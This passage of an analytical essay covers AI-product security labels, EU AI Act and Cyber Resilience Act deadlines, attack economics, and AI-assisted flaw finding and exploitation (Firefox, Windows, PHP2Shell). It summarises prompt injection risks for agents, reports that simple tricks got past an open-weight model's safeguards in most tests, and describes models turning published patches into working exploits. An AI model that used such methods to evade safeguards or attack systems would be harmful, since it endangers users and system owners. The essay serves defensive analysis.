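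Three changes address the weaknesses described above. AI-specific cybersecurity is now a separate value, so good documentation of something else cannot raise its grade. The company first determines how much protection the application needs, and this sets a minimum grade for each criterion. If the need is high, the minimum is an A, so a product like the one in the worked example, with a high need for protection and a bad security grade, would fail. The result applies only to the version the company assessed, and lapses if the system, its purpose or its surroundings change significantly.

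The new standard still relies on self-assessment, with optional outside validation. A pass does not show how much risk remains. The OECD catalogue listed no use cases for the standard. It is not meant for high-risk systems, where a security failure could do the most harm.

### What the law requires, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it explicitly covers data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The act became law in 2024, but the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according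 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

A maker that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a standard can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. A year later, the European Parliament timeline listed only one published harmonised standard, on quality management.

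The standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives its publication date as 15 May 2026, with comments open until 15 July. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". If the final text does, it will be stricter than R1.6, because a documented measure that does not work would no longer be enough.

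Much of what Bosch makes will fall under different rules. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead. Cars already had their own type-approval rules, including a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity.

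The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most other products with digital elements, is further along. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the vulnerability, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The last deadline suits ordinary software better than a learned model, because a vulnerability in a learned model may have no complete fix.

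The main duties of the act, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. They include providing security updates for at least five years in most cases. R1.7 would give an A to a maker that openly offered six months of updates, but the act will make such a short period unlawful for most products. This supports Peylo's view that legislation expresses what society expects of a product, but it also narrows the role of a voluntary label. A label can still help buyers choose among products that exceed the legal minimum.

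### AI agents

Grades are hardest to keep up to date for AI agents, which can gain new powers after sale. Syrko Kulas of the Cyberagentur, a German federal agency for cybersecurity research, argues in the agency's *AI needs Security from the Start* that people must treat agents as "security-critical systems from the outset", because agents can trigger actions as well as make recommendations. Kulas contributed to the security chapter of Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), a guide for companies.

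The chapter describes security as something to control continuously, not verify once when a system goes into service. One reason is that agents often work through interfaces designed on the assumption that a reasonable person would operate them. Another is that prompt injection remains unsolved. Bitkom therefore recommends limiting the damage by giving agents only the access they need, keeping their credentials short-lived, restricting their connections to other systems, monitoring them, and having people oversee decisions with serious consequences. The guide also warns that relying only on a filter for suspicious prompts can create a false sense of security.

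This agrees with Peylo's claim that a maker has to maintain trust throughout a product's life, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed grade on the product. An agent may get good grades while it can only read documents, but if its owner connects it to the company's e-mail a week later, a prompt injection can do far more damage. Under MISSION KI, the new connection would probably count as a significant change and invalidate the result. VDE SPEC 90012 gives credit for continuous monitoring but has no rule for when a grade expires, so the agent could keep its old grades.

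## AI in cyber defence and the cost of an attack

Peylo has said far less about using AI for defence than about securing AI products. In the CyberCompare interview, he calls AI "incredibly exciting" and says companies can also use it to protect products and reduce complexity. He gives no example, but the interviewer mentions anomaly detection, in which a system learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it.

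When Peylo referred to reducing complexity, he may have meant sorting through more events than people can read. *Guidelines Do Not Deter Attackers*, GIT SICHERHEIT's 2026 interview with Deutsche Telekom's security chief, Thomas Tschersich, reports that 2,500 experts at the company fend off 76 million attacks a day. That would be one attack per expert about every three seconds, day and night, so machines must be blocking nearly all of them.

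Peylo's interview probably dates from around early 2022, because CyberCompare lists it next to an article on its Benchmark Report 01/22. He was therefore speaking before language models could search software for flaws as well as an expert can. CyberCompare, which interviewed him, also wasn't independent. McKinsey, which helped build CyberCompare, describes it in the case study *Keeping companies safer by matching them with the right cybersecurity providers* as a Bosch subsidiary that helps companies choose among thousands of security providers. In the same case study, Peylo praises CyberCompare's service to outside customers and to Bosch's own units.

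The interviewer asked Peylo whether Microsoft and Google would become unbeatable because they hold most of the data for training defences. Peylo granted that they have a lot of expertise, but said a company can outsource its security along with its IT only if one provider's cloud products meet all its needs, and he didn't know many companies that could do this. The answer suits a firm that earns its money by comparing providers. It is probably still right for a manufacturer, since a cloud provider can monitor e-mail and servers but usually not factory machines or the boilers in customers' cellars.

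### Attacks as a business

Peylo describes professional attackers as "the dark side of digitalization". They run platforms and services much as legitimate software companies do, so each additional attack costs them very little. He therefore thinks defences work especially well when they make attacks harder to scale, and he says there would be fewer attackers if each attack cost more.

In an invented example, a successful attack brings in 20,000 euros and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each attempt then brings in 200 euros on average, so an attacker who spends 250 euros per attempt loses money. If AI cuts that cost to 50 euros, the attack becomes profitable even though nobody's defences have got worse. To make it unprofitable again through better defences alone, defenders have to push the chance of success below 0.25%, which means stopping more than three quarters of the attacks that used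 to get through.

Attackers also have to prepare, for instance by writing the program that exploits a flaw. With $N$ targets, a chance of success $p$, a gain $G$, a cost per attempt $c$ and a preparation cost $F$, an attack pays if

$$N(pG - c) > F$$

After spending 50 euros on each attempt, the attacker in the example earns 150 euros per target on average. If preparation costs 90,000 euros, the attacker needs more than 600 targets to make a profit, but if AI cuts that cost to 900 euros, seven are enough. Some products have been fairly safe because too few people own them to make an attack worth preparing, and they lose that protection when preparation becomes cheap.

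Peylo doesn't name any measures that keep an attack from scaling, but one would be to give every device a different password, so that a stolen password opens only one device. Fast updates would also help, because they shorten the time in which an attacker can reuse an exploit.

The interviewer suggested banning ransom payments or trade in cryptocurrencies. Peylo replied that bans are hard to enforce internationally and don't show much promise. In the example, a payment ban that stopped three out of four victims from paying would cut the average gain to 5,000 euros, and an attempt costing 50 euros would only break even. Such a ban could thus reduce the attacker's average return as much as a fourfold improvement in defence. This depends on whether victims would obey the ban, and Peylo offers no evidence on that. His objection is strongest where attackers can move on to countries without a ban,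 and weaker for victims such as public hospitals, whose payments a government can check.

### On the receiving end

On 2 and 3 April 2025, CyberCompare held a security conference in Ludwigsburg. Its programme listed Peylo for a session called "Protecting the receiving End", together with Inés Atug of HypoVereinsbank and Daniel Fai of Procter & Gamble. According to the session description, active defence is not an option for businesses "for the time being", while passive defence lets the attacker take the initiative and choose the time and methods. The description is unsigned, so Peylo may not have written it.

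"Active defence" can mean different things. In *Active defence*, a talk for the EU's network security agency, Ciobanu (2017) used the term for decoy systems and false data that slow attackers and help investigators trace them, and distinguished this from hacking back. Companies can already set up decoys, so the session description presumably referred to breaking into the attacker's systems. Germany's 2023 national security strategy ruled out hacking back even for the state. By November 2025, however, the interior minister was pushing for powers to disable servers abroad, according to *Aktive Cyberabwehr 2025-2029* (2025), an event notice from the German think tank interface.

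Decoys fit Peylo's argument about costs rather well. If half of an attacker's attempts hit decoys, the average attempt in the example is worth 100 euros instead of 200. The attacker still decides when to strike, but AI lets defenders win back some of the initiative by searching their own software for flaws before anyone else does.

### Finding flaws and exploiting the fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to pursue much the same aim as Peylo. *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Mozilla tried to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. In 2026 Mozilla used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search the browser's code, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that search. An older model had led to 22 fixes in an earlier release.

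Mozilla concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". Attackers used to have the advantage because they could put months of expensive human work into finding a single flaw, while defenders had to find all of them. If discovery is cheap and the number of flaws is finite, defenders can eventually find them all. This is good evidence for Peylo's view that security starts in software development, though no one can tell from 271 fixes how many flaws remain.

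Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes corrections to Firefox's code before users receive them, and in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker could do in that time. They gave the corrections to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and allowed it up to 48 hours per attempt. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user would only have had to open the attacker's web page for the attack to steal a file from their computer. Setting up the experiment took more than 100,000 dollars of research, after which each attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing.

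This is close to the business Peylo describes. The same page can attack one visitor or ten thousand, and at ten thousand the exploit costs ten cents per person. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so Mozilla's large search had clearly not found everything. Attacks on Google's Chrome failed despite similar spending, and Ament and colleagues do not claim that AI favours either attackers or defenders overall.

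Keeping source code secret helps less than one might hope. Anthropic gave 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to the model Mythos Preview, which turned them into eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Peylo's old lesson of installing patches promptly now applies to software makers too, because they have to get a fix to users within days of revealing it.

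### Six or seven months

Defenders can often use the strongest models before most attackers can. Companies such as Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, where they can restrict access and watch for misuse. They can't do either with open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

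Defenders in a restricted programme have used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same analysis, published by Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's maker, but this finding is consistent with that of Ament and colleagues, who encountered no refusals.

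The head start may be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One of its tests was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost about 85 dollars with the closed models and 46 dollars with GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 stalled at about the eleventh of 32 steps, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The price of a run is therefore not what an attacker would pay for a successful attack.

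Half a year is plenty of time to fix a browser that gets a new version every week. A company like Bosch, by contrast, has to find the flaw in a heating controller, test the fix on every model it has sold, and get it onto devices whose owners may never have installed an update. The head start is worth much less to such a company unless it can update its products remotely, a capability it has to build in from the start.

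### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best real test so far came in October 2026, when the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published on the day of the release, researchers had reported the flaws after audits with models from OpenAI and Google.

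OpenAI presented this as a case of AI finding a flaw before attackers did. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives a slightly different history, in which researchers had already found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. On this account, AI mainly made known bugs dangerous, which an attacker could have done just as well.

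The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October, but word got out early. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

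The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm described a suspected Chinese campaign that had combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw and reached servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers took control of 25 servers and had used AI to help build their tools, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

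Whittaker credits the early fixes at the large hosts, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both reasons fit Peylo's argument, since the early fixes removed a huge number of targets at once and that difficulty kept the cost of preparation high. But the suspected Chinese campaign shows a gap in the argument, because making attacks harder to scale does little against someone who needs only one victim and isn't trying to make a profit. Those attackers tailored their exploit to one firewall product and apparently wanted access to particular networks.

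The defenders' success was also incomplete. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October, and some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed a related flaw in November that reopened the route to an attack. Whittaker adds that the foundation receives a growing number of bug reports while the number of PHP contributors stays about the same. AI has reduced the work of finding flaws much faster than the work of repairing them. So far it seems to help defenders more where a well-staffed maker can update its software quickly, and attackers more where nobody is responsible for updates or users ignore them.

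### What deters an attacker

Tschersich warns that guidelines do not deter attackers, while Peylo treats laws and standards as part of digital trust and helped start VDE SPEC 90012. The example can reconcile these positions, because in its terms a rule matters to an attacker if it changes the gain, the cost or the chance of success. A duty to write documents changes none of these by itself, but a duty to supply security updates for five years lowers the chance of success. Tschersich also warns of attackers who use AI to exploit vulnerabilities in seconds. If he is right, some customers will get updates too late even under a good rule, and the product needs other protections until the patch arrives.

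Others in the German industry put less weight on AI. Bechtle's *AI doesn't really change much in cybersecurity* is an interview with Benjamin Bachmann, the security chief of the industrial services company Bilfinger. In *Security means to reduce vulnerability* (Lüber, 2026), the hacker Linus Neumann, who like Bachmann was on the programme in Ludwigsburg, blames "our own vulnerability" rather than an all-powerful enemy. Neumann is right that the remedy is to reduce vulnerability, since old, unpatched software was the problem in both the PHP case and Peylo's own break-in. But when a working browser attack costs 1,000 dollars, companies have considerably less time to patch such software.

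The AI that a company uses for defence can also cause damage. A model that can break into the product it is testing may also be able to break into other people's systems if it can reach them. A manufacturer that uses an AI system to look for flaws in its products therefore has to restrict which networks the system can reach, and check that the restrictions work before testing begins.
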